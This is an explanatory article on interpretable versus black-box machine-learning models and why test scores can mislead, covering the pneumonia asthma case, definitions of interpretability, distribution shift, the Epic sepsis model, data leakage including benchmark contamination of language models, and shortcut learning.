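# Interpretable and black-box machine learning: what the terms mean and why reliability is hard for people to judge

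## What "interpretable" and "black box" mean

Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which programs derive rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The result is a model: a formula that takes in facts about a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and returns a prediction. Hospitals, banks, courts and scientists use such models. Roughly, a model is interpretable if people can follow how it gets from the facts to the prediction, and a black box if they cannot. Researchers disagree about how to make this definition precise. The disagreement has practical consequences, because a model can do well on its makers' tests and still fail on new cases, and a person who cannot follow the model has few ways to predict the failure.

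Most of the models at issue come from supervised learning. Their makers collect past cases, each with features (the recorded facts) and a label (the known answer). A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the formula, until the predictions match the labels closely. The makers then run a held-out test, which measures accuracy on cases they kept out of training.

### The pneumonia model

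In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions studied whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe that project and reanalyze one of its datasets with newer methods. The project's aim was to estimate each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for low-risk patients than a hospital stay. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Its 46 features include age, history of asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings, and the label is whether the patient died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

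Logistic regression, the simplest model in the comparison, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products to a constant. A fixed formula turns the total, *s*, into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The weights and the constant are the parameters. A patient of average risk in these data has a score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. A feature that adds one point to the score raises that probability to about 23%, and a feature with a negative weight lowers it. Anyone can see how asthma affects the model's prediction by looking up one number, its weight.

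A neural network also computes weighted sums, but many of them, in layers. Each unit in the first layer forms its own weighted sum of the features and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on up to the prediction. Asthma enters every sum in the first layer, and its effect on the final probability depends on the patient's other features, so no single parameter contains that effect.

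Researchers often compare such models by their AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC also depends on who is in the sample. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a case from the literature on in vitro fertilisation in which the reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases that any model would have ranked correctly.

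The neural networks did better by this measure. On one of the project's datasets they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the set of 14,199 patients they led by about 0.02. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. They were alarmed by a rule from a different method, which was less accurate than the networks but produced if-then rules that people could read. According to that rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

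The rule described a true pattern in the data, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below the average. They state this as background and don't report a comparison of the care that patients with and without asthma received, though their explanation is plausible. A hospital that relied on the rule for admissions would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

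The held-out test did not reveal this, and probably could not have, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. If the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care, the rule made the predictions for them more accurate and, if anything, raised the AUC.

Because the neural networks had learned from the same patients, the researchers inferred that they must have picked up the asthma rule too, though nobody had seen it in them. Asthma alone would not have been a reason to drop the networks, because the researchers could have removed the feature, retrained without asthmatic patients, or relabelled those patients as deaths. They were worried about similar patterns that no one had thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive care, and a network trained on their records might then score pregnancy as protective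 without anyone noticing. Logistic regression had the asthma flaw as well, but a researcher could find the weight for asthma and set it to zero or make it positive.

The 2015 reanalysis gives that worry some support. Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees. In the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana described the additive model as being as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not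 noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but they present this only as something to investigate.

### Complicated models and secret ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary, so that its owner keeps the workings secret. Some models are both. The neural networks of the 1990s were black boxes because of their complexity. Their makers could see every parameter but still could not tell how the networks used pregnancy.

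Rudin's main example of a model that is secret but not very complex is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks outsiders could interpret it if the company published it. Outsiders who want to check a complicated but open model at least know which variables go in and what form the calculation takes, and can run the model on their own cases. They may not be able to do even that if the model is secret, however simple it is. Companies that want to keep a model secret also have a reason to make it more complex, because rivals could easily reverse-engineer a model with only a few terms.

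During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. The ratings described the air as ideal for outdoor activity while several other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin complains that because the model is secret, outsiders will never learn what went wrong. The cause could have been a bad sensor or a basic flaw in the model, which would need very different repairs.

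Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate. The first and third correspond fairly closely to Rudin's two grounds. Technical illiteracy has no counterpart in Rudin's scheme, and it is a useful addition because it locates the problem in the reader. Even if a hospital published all the weights of its logistic regression, a doctor who didn't know what log-odds are would not understand the model any better. Caruana and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. They graph even yes-or-no features such as asthma, where a single number would do, partly because some users are less comfortable with numbers.

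Rudin's positive definition concerns how people build a model. An interpretable model, on her account, is one whose makers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. The constraints differ from one domain to the next, so she expects no all-purpose definition. Rudin and colleagues write the idea as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f} \; \big[\, L(f) + C \, P(f) \,\big]$$

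Here *f* is a candidate model from some family, *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on average over the training cases, and *P* is a penalty that grows as the model gets harder to interpret. Ordinary training minimises the loss alone. The penalty might count the features the model uses, and the constant *C* sets how much accuracy the model's makers will give up for a smaller penalty. They can also impose hard constraints, such as requiring that the predicted risk never fall when a certain feature rises. Such a constraint on asthma would have blocked the asthma rule, if somebody had thought to impose it.

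Which penalty makes sense depends on the data. For tables of meaningful features, such as the pneumonia records, a model with few terms is usually easier to follow. It would be strange, though, to call a photograph classifier interpretable because it uses only a handful of pixels. For images, Rudin and colleagues prefer networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples.

The definition is more useful for building a model than for judging a finished one, because it sets no threshold for interpretability. Rudin and colleagues concede that a model which solves the optimisation problem may still not be interpretable enough to use in practice, and they compare the search for one best measure of interpretability to the search for one best measure of accuracy. The comparison is imperfect. Two researchers who choose different accuracy measures can each compute a number and see that they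 differ, but no penalty term measures whether a doctor understands a model, because that depends on the doctor.

### What it takes to follow a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covered several ideas. He uses "transparency" to mean understanding how the model itself works, and distinguishes three senses of it.

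Simulatability is the strictest meaning of "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A logistic regression on 46 features is simulatable if an hour with a calculator counts as reasonable.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. For example, one branching point in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model whose inputs nobody can interpret is not decomposable, whatever its form. Lipton also warns that a weight can look more meaningful than it is. A linear model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether its features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight is easy to read either way, but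 a reader who took it for the effect of the vaccine could be badly wrong.

Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Deep neural networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. This kind of transparency bears on whether retraining a model will give a sensible result, but has little to do with understanding a finished model.

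A model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another, so Lipton argues against classifying whole families of models as interpretable or uninterpretable. He argues that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a tree with twenty yes-or-no questions along every path can have about a million endpoints, while a network with three inputs, one hidden layer of two units and one output has eleven parameters. A person could work through the network's calculations by hand but could not keep the whole tree in mind.

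A doctor can still follow the tree for one patient far more easily than she can survey the whole tree, because each patient passes through only twenty of its questions and each question is in plain language. Lipton allows for this by splitting simulatability in two, according to the size of the whole model or the work needed for one prediction. Someone who has done the small network's sums may still have no idea what a hidden unit stands for. So the tree is decomposable and the small network is simulatable, and which is easier to follow depends on what the person is trying to do. Lipton's argument is conceptual. It shows that knowing whether a model is a tree or a network isn't enough to tell how interpretable it is. It leaves open how often real networks are small enough for this to matter, and those in commercial use have far more than eleven parameters.

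Lipton contrasts transparency with post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a trained model's prediction without necessarily showing how the model works. The explanation may be a sentence of text, a picture that highlights part of an image, or a list of similar past cases. This approach is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged, so developers don't have to give up any accuracy.

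Lipton points out that human experts are interpretable only in this way. No one can step through the calculations in a radiologist's brain. She can give reasons for her diagnosis, but the process that produced the reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the diagnosis. Lipton also warns that explanations can hide discrimination. Institutions have cited an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" to explain admissions decisions that discriminated by race or gender, and a method that people tune to produce satisfying explanations could end up doing the same.

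One reason to treat the two cases differently is that people have long experience of how doctors go wrong, and a second doctor will often spot the first one's mistakes. Lipton suggests that handing control to a model does no harm only if the model tends to err where humans also err. The asthma rule fails this condition, because few doctors would send an asthmatic with pneumonia home in the belief that asthma is protective.

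### Interpretable to whom, and for what

The other half of Caruana and colleagues' paper describes a second additive model, trained to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They call it intelligible, although it has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. It plainly doesn't meet the standard of simulatability, but it may meet the standard of decomposability, because each term is a graph that a reader can inspect.

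Caruana and colleagues show, for each of three patients, the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. One patient, with a predicted probability of 0.93, had been in hospital 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor can see from these terms why the model scores this patient so high. But someone at the hospital checking whether the model contains anything like the asthma rule would have thousands of graphs to go through, and a dangerous term could be far down the list for most patients. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, which helps, but a term that matters greatly to a small group of patients can rank low overall.

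The term "interpretable" is incomplete unless it specifies who the reader is and what the reader wants to do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. It also lists factors that might change what a reader needs. A clinician at the bedside has to understand the output quickly, while a scientist may spend hours on it. A rejected loan applicant wants the reason for one decision, whereas a person looking for bias wants the general pattern. Experts group information into larger units than novices do, so they may find the same page of rules easier to take in.

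They also complain that researchers mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and they propose experiments to replace it. The most direct experiment gives people an explanation and a new input and asks them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Another asks them how the input would have to change for the output to change. They prefer a trial with real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, that measures whether the users catch more errors. They think studies that only count terms or rules, without human subjects, make sense only after someone has shown that the count tracks what people understand. Under these proposals, researchers can test whether a given model is interpretable to a given group of people, which is considerably better than labelling all trees readable and all networks opaque.

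The most useful definition for judging reliability combines the two ideas. A model is interpretable to a person if that person can follow how it works without a second model to explain it. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because they are too complex or because the model's owner keeps them secret.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly and uses "explainable" for training a second model to account for a black box. Lipton treats post-hoc explanation as one variety of interpretability, so he would count a black box with a heat map attached as interpretable in one sense, while Rudin would not. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability through the ability to explain, and they want their experiments to work equally well whether the explanation is the model itself or something added later.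 Caruana and colleagues mostly write "intelligible".

Rudin and colleagues object that the mixed usage obscures the choice between explaining a black box and using an interpretable model. Most of the literature, they write, explains black boxes without asking whether an interpretable model would have been as accurate. The wording can also matter in law. Rudin observed that the "right to an explanation" in the European Union's data-protection regulation requires only an explanation, not an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. If it did not, a company could comply by giving an explanation that was plausible but wrong.

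### What accuracy leaves out

Lipton argues that people ask for an interpretation of a model, even one that predicts well, because they want something that the standard performance measures don't capture. Those measures are calculated only from the predictions and the correct answers. If trust in a model meant only confidence in its accuracy, he argues, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. He attributes the demand for interpretation to a mismatch between the formal objective, which is performance on test data, and the real consequences of using the model.

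The pneumonia project fits this description. Its formal objective was to predict who would die given the care hospitals were already providing, but the hospitals needed to know who would die if sent home. The answers are probably close for most patients, but they differ for asthmatics, and the AUC doesn't measure the difference. Lipton's other example is hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethical conduct and legality but can write down a formula only for productivity.

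Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to incompletely specified goals, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it. But when something is missing from the statement of the problem, no error bar reflects the gap. For example, a clinical system may optimise cholesterol control while ignoring whether patients will keep taking the drug. The makers of a loan model may protect the groups they thought of but overlook a bias they did not foresee. No one can list every situation in which a complex system such as a self-driving car might fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an explanation is one way to make such gaps visible. Where people can state the missing goal, Lipton would rather they add it to the objective.

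So some systems need no interpretation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of sorting letters by postal code, where errors have minor consequences, and aircraft collision avoidance, which people trust after long study and validation. Rudin and colleagues make a similar exemption for low-stakes uses such as advertising, but they want interpretability even in very reliable self-driving cars, because after a crash somebody will need to know the reason. These positions are compatible because long validation can justify using a system but does little to help someone investigate a failure afterwards.

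Rudin and colleagues argue that interpretability lets people decide whether to trust a model, rather than creating trust, as is commonly thought. People may well decide not to trust it. In the pneumonia project, reading the rules led the researchers to distrust models they had not been able to read.

That decision depended on the readers as much as on the rules. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knows. Other patterns in the same data are just as visible but much harder to judge. In the additive model, the risk of death jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement and a change of insurance explain the first jump. For the second, they wonder whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or whether the jump is an accident of the fitting. They can see both jumps on the graph but cannot tell from it which explanation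 is right.

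## What a test score guarantees and what it leaves open

The asthma rule passed the pneumonia researchers' held-out test. Such a test provides a mathematical guarantee, but only for new cases from the same source as the old ones.

### The held-out test

Makers hold some cases back from training because a model can score perfectly on its training cases by memorising them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) summarise the standard routine in *Predicting is not Understanding*. The makers split their data at random into a training set and a validation set. They choose a family of models, such as neural networks of a certain shape, then train one on the training set and score it on the validation set. They keep changing details such as the number of layers and retraining until the validation score stops improving.

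When makers try many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest validation score, that score will be too high because it is partly due to luck. Careful makers therefore set aside a third portion of the data, the test set, and use it once, on the finished model.

The resulting accuracy is still an estimate. What the makers want to know is the true accuracy, the share of cases the model would get right if the same source went on supplying them forever. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 how far apart the two numbers can plausibly be. If $n$ is the number of independent test cases, $\hat a$ the measured accuracy and $a$ the true accuracy, then for any margin $\varepsilon$

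$$\Pr\big(|\hat a - a| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Solving for $\varepsilon$ with the right-hand side set to 5% gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$. With 10,000 test cases the margin is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. The margin is 2.1 points for the 4,352 patients in the pneumonia test and nearly 14 points for 100 patients.

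The formula includes nothing about the inside of the model, so the bound is the same for a logistic regression and for a neural network with billions of parameters. It holds even if nobody understands either model, which is a large part of the case for using black boxes.

The formula applies to accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. An AUC compares cases of one outcome with cases of the other, so a shortage of either makes it imprecise, however large the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, re-examined a model for predicting civil wars whose test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's makers had reported an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

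The guarantee also requires that the makers choose the model before looking at the test cases. If they score 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 cases and report the best, the chances of a misleading score add up and the margin widens to about 2.3 points, which is still tolerable. But if they use each test score to design the next model, the test set becomes a second validation set and this calculation no longer applies. The cases must also be independent, so ten scans of one patient don't count as ten cases.

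### When the data come from somewhere else

Suppose a model moves from the hospital that supplied its data to another one. Call the two distributions of patients *P* and *Q*. Statisticians measure the difference between them by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any event *A*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The model being wrong about a patient is one such event, and its probability is the model's error rate. So when the model is used in a new setting, its error rate can change by at most the total variation distance.

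A model's accuracy can fall by that much. If 5% of patients at the first hospital and 30% at the second are transfers from elsewhere, and the patients are otherwise alike, the distance between the two patient populations is 0.25. A model that gets every transfer wrong and everyone else right is 95% accurate at the first hospital and 70% accurate at the second. Another model, which makes its mistakes on a random 5% of patients, is 95% accurate at both. A test at the first hospital gives the two models the same score unless the testers score transfers separately.

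In practice nobody can use this bound to predict a drop. Medical records have so many features that estimating the distance would take an enormous sample. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If one hospital prints a small mark on all its X-rays and the other doesn't, the distance is 1, the largest possible value, yet a model that ignores the mark might lose no accuracy. The drop depends on which cues the model uses, which can't be determined from the test score.

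Researchers call any difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift, and they classify shifts by what changes. Write *x* for the features and *y* for the outcome. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P(x)*, changes while *P(y | x)* stays the same. The new hospital might have older patients, but a patient with given features has the same risk as before. The model can still do worse because it had few older patients to learn from.

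In label shift, also called prevalence shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so *P(y)* changes, while *P(x | y)* stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, a larger share of patients have the disease, but those who have it show much the same symptoms as earlier patients with the disease did.

In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome, *P(y | x)*, changes for reasons other than prevalence, so patients with the same inputs face a different risk than before. The pneumonia hospitals would have caused such a shift if they had followed the asthma rule, because sending asthmatics home would have ended the intensive care that kept their death rate low. More data from before the change would not have helped, since those patients had all received the old treatment.

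Real changes usually mix the three, but the effect of prevalence alone is easy to calculate. Take a test for a disease with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the sick) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of the healthy). If $\pi$ is the prevalence, the share of positive results that are right is

$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

At a clinic where 34% of patients have the disease, 340 of every 1,000 patients are sick. The test flags 306 of them and 66 of the 660 healthy patients, so a positive result is right 82% of the time. At a clinic where 1% have the disease, the test flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 8% of the time.

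The accuracy and AUC are both 90% at each clinic, and the AUC doesn't depend on how many of the patients are sick. A doctor at the second clinic who had read only those two figures wouldn't know that eleven out of twelve alarms would be false. Anyone who knows the local prevalence can easily correct for this, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may change if, for instance, the second clinic sees mostly milder cases.

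### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, so it was a black box mainly because Epic kept it secret.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. External validation means testing a model on patients from a place that did not supply its training data. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays from late 2018 and 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.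 With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from external validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

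*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names two likely causes of the gap besides the move to new hospitals. Epic had compared the model's predictions with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria, so the company and the outside researchers were partly measuring different things. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order may look accurate but comes too late to help.

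Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, avoids the earlier problems with predictors and labels, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and Currey's team tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using the scores the software produced in real time. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

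| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score needed | Flagged encounters that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis.

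The table also shows the prevalence effect in real data. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but its flags are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differ too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. For example, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught with 37.

Several design choices make the model look slightly better. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the results don't show how it would perform at a hospital that skips that step. The model's alerts were also live, and they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures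 and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. This is less of a concern because the researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch. The workload is still heavy, as staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

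### Does a good score predict good scores elsewhere?

A hospital choosing between two models might accept that both will do worse in use than on the test, but still hope that the one with the higher test score will perform better. Researchers have mainly used image classifiers to study whether such rankings hold, because there are many of them and testing them takes few resources.

Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories on which researchers had competed for most of a decade. They followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain a point or two at most. The order of the models hardly changed, which suggests that the drop did not come from years of tuning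 to the old test images, since the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Even a careful attempt to sample from the same source had changed the data enough to lower accuracy by much more than the statistical margin.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and other data. It plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, and the points often fell close to a straight line on suitably rescaled axes. Where this pattern holds, a buyer can choose the model with the best ordinary test score, but someone still has to test it on the new data to find out how much its accuracy drops. One of the weaker correlations came from tissue images, where the models were tested on images from a new hospital,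 a situation close to the one doctors face.

Teney and colleagues object in principle that accuracy on familiar data cannot select the best model for new data without some further assumption. Training and validation constrain what a model does on familiar data, and many models can satisfy those constraints while behaving differently elsewhere. In their example, the training photographs show birds in nature and cars in cities. A model can succeed on these by recognising either the object or the background, but only recognising the object will work for a bird in a street. The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found are compatible with this objection, but they describe particular datasets and models, so a hospital can't assume that its own case will follow one.

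More recently, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Ghassemi and colleagues argue that a straight-line relationship between models' scores on the original and new tests can result from pooling cases that behave in opposite ways. Suppose a fifth of the patients at a new site belong to some subgroup. Model A is right for 70% of the subgroup and 80% of everyone else, and model B for 50% and 90%. Overall, B is right for 82% of patients and A for 78%. If B also scored higher on the original test, the model that did better there does better at the new site too, as expected. Yet for the subgroup B is much worse than A, and no better than a coin toss if the question is yes-or-no.

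Salaudeen and colleagues wrote a procedure that searches the shifted data for subsets in which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted data. A search designed to find reversals will find some by luck, so small subsets would be weak evidence. Subsets this large are harder to dismiss, and the researchers report that the cases within them tend to have something recognisable in common. The procedure is hard to use when choosing a model because it needs correct answers for the new data and many models to compare, and a hospital buying its first model usually has neither.

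### When the answers leak into training

Test scores are often invalid, contrary to what this section has assumed so far, because information about the test cases has reached the model during training. Kapoor and Narayanan call this leakage, and they extend the term to any spurious link between features and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. In a survey of earlier reviews, they found that leakage affected 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the count on Princeton University's page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Of these, 156 come from a single review of legal research, which covered 171 papers.

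The surveyed reviews were not a systematic sample, so these counts do not show how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Some leaks are plain mistakes, such as testing on the training data or leaving copies of the same case in both sets. Others are easier to miss. A geneticist with thousands of genes and a hundred patients might pick the genes that correlate most strongly with the disease before splitting the patients into training and test sets. Some of those genes correlate with the disease by chance, and they do so in the test set too because she used all the patients to pick them. One model predicted high blood pressure from features that included drugs for treating it. One study of tissue images put samples from the same patients in both the training and test sets, though its claim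 was about new patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when the test cases don't represent the population that a scientific claim is about. One study of autism, for instance, left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. This definition of leakage is broader than the usual one and includes part of the problem of distribution shift. They use it because unrepresentative test cases, like other forms of leakage, make the reported accuracy too high for the claim.

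Kapoor and Narayanan's most detailed case is the prediction of civil war. Political scientists had long used logistic regression on facts such as national income, and several recent papers claimed that more complex models did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed the 12 papers they found on the subject with complete code and data. Four contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. Correcting the leaks eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

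The preprint of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), explains how one of the leaks worked. Muchlinski and colleagues had trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and reported an AUC of 0.94 on separate test data. But over 95% of the values in those test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no values at all. The researchers filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the rest of the data. They ran it on the training and test cases together and included the outcome, which was whether a war had broken out. The program could therefore use the fact that a country had gone to war to estimate its agricultural exports. This put information about the outcome into the filled-in values, which the random forest then used to predict that same outcome.

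When the missing values were filled in correctly, the AUC fell to 0.64, below the 0.68 of the best logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism on artificial data by deleting values at random and refilling them in the same faulty way. The more values they deleted, the higher the measured accuracy rose, even though deleting data cannot make prediction easier.

Being readable did not protect a model from this leak. One of the older logistic regressions fell from a reported 0.90 to 0.57 once the leak was removed. The error was in how the data were prepared, so a reader who understood every weight could still have missed it. Two published critiques of the original paper missed it, and it remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply. Another of the four leaks would have been easier to spot from a list of features, because the features included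 the number of civil wars in progress. With such features removed, none of the models in the paper with that leak did better than assuming each country would do what it did the year before.

Benchmarks for large language models have a version of the same problem, because developers train these models on public text and code that may contain the test questions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of how well such models repair software. Each problem comes from a real fault in public code, and a model passes if its repair satisfies hidden checks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, which had created the set, recommended that developers stop using it.

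OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, making up to 15 attempts to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training. It does not say how many of the 500 problems each model had seen or how many points this added to its score, so nobody can correct the old scores.

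The hidden checks were faulty as well. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. Some checks required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. A competent programmer might therefore fail about 82 of the 500 problems, so a score much above 84% would suggest memory more than skill. The best published score had just reached 80.9%.

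OpenAI suggested a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement because it had found fewer signs that models had seen the answers. It later audited that set too and now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

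## How accurate models come to depend on the wrong cues

Data leakage makes a test score invalid. But even without leakage, a model can score well by using a cue that will be useless at another hospital, because ordinary training favours any cue that predicts the answer in the training data.

### Why training picks up any cue that predicts

Logistic regression shows the mechanism most clearly. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the average loss, and the size and direction of each step depend on the slope of the loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slope for the weight of feature *j* is

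$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\,x_{ij}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if patient *i* has the disease and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the probability the model currently predicts, and $x_{ij}$ is the value of the feature for that patient. The weight keeps changing until the sum reaches zero, so a feature gains influence as long as it correlates with the model's remaining errors. The formula does not include the reason a feature correlates with the disease, so a shadow on the lung and a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray enter it in the same way.

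If the sum is zero for a yes-or-no feature, the average predicted probability of disease among training cases with that feature equals the actual rate of disease among them. Suppose 34% of training X-rays with a certain stamp show pneumonia, and 1% of those without it do. A fully trained logistic regression that includes the stamp as a feature will predict 34% on average for the stamped X-rays and 1% for the rest. Neural networks are more complicated, but they are trained to lower the same kind of loss with the same kind of steps.

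Relying on one cue can also keep a model from learning another. Once the model can predict most outcomes from the stamp, its remaining errors are small, and using the shadow on the lung would reduce them only slightly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a related tendency called simplicity bias. When several cues predict the answer, neural networks tend to use the simple ones, such as a colour cast or a watermark, and ignore the complicated ones.

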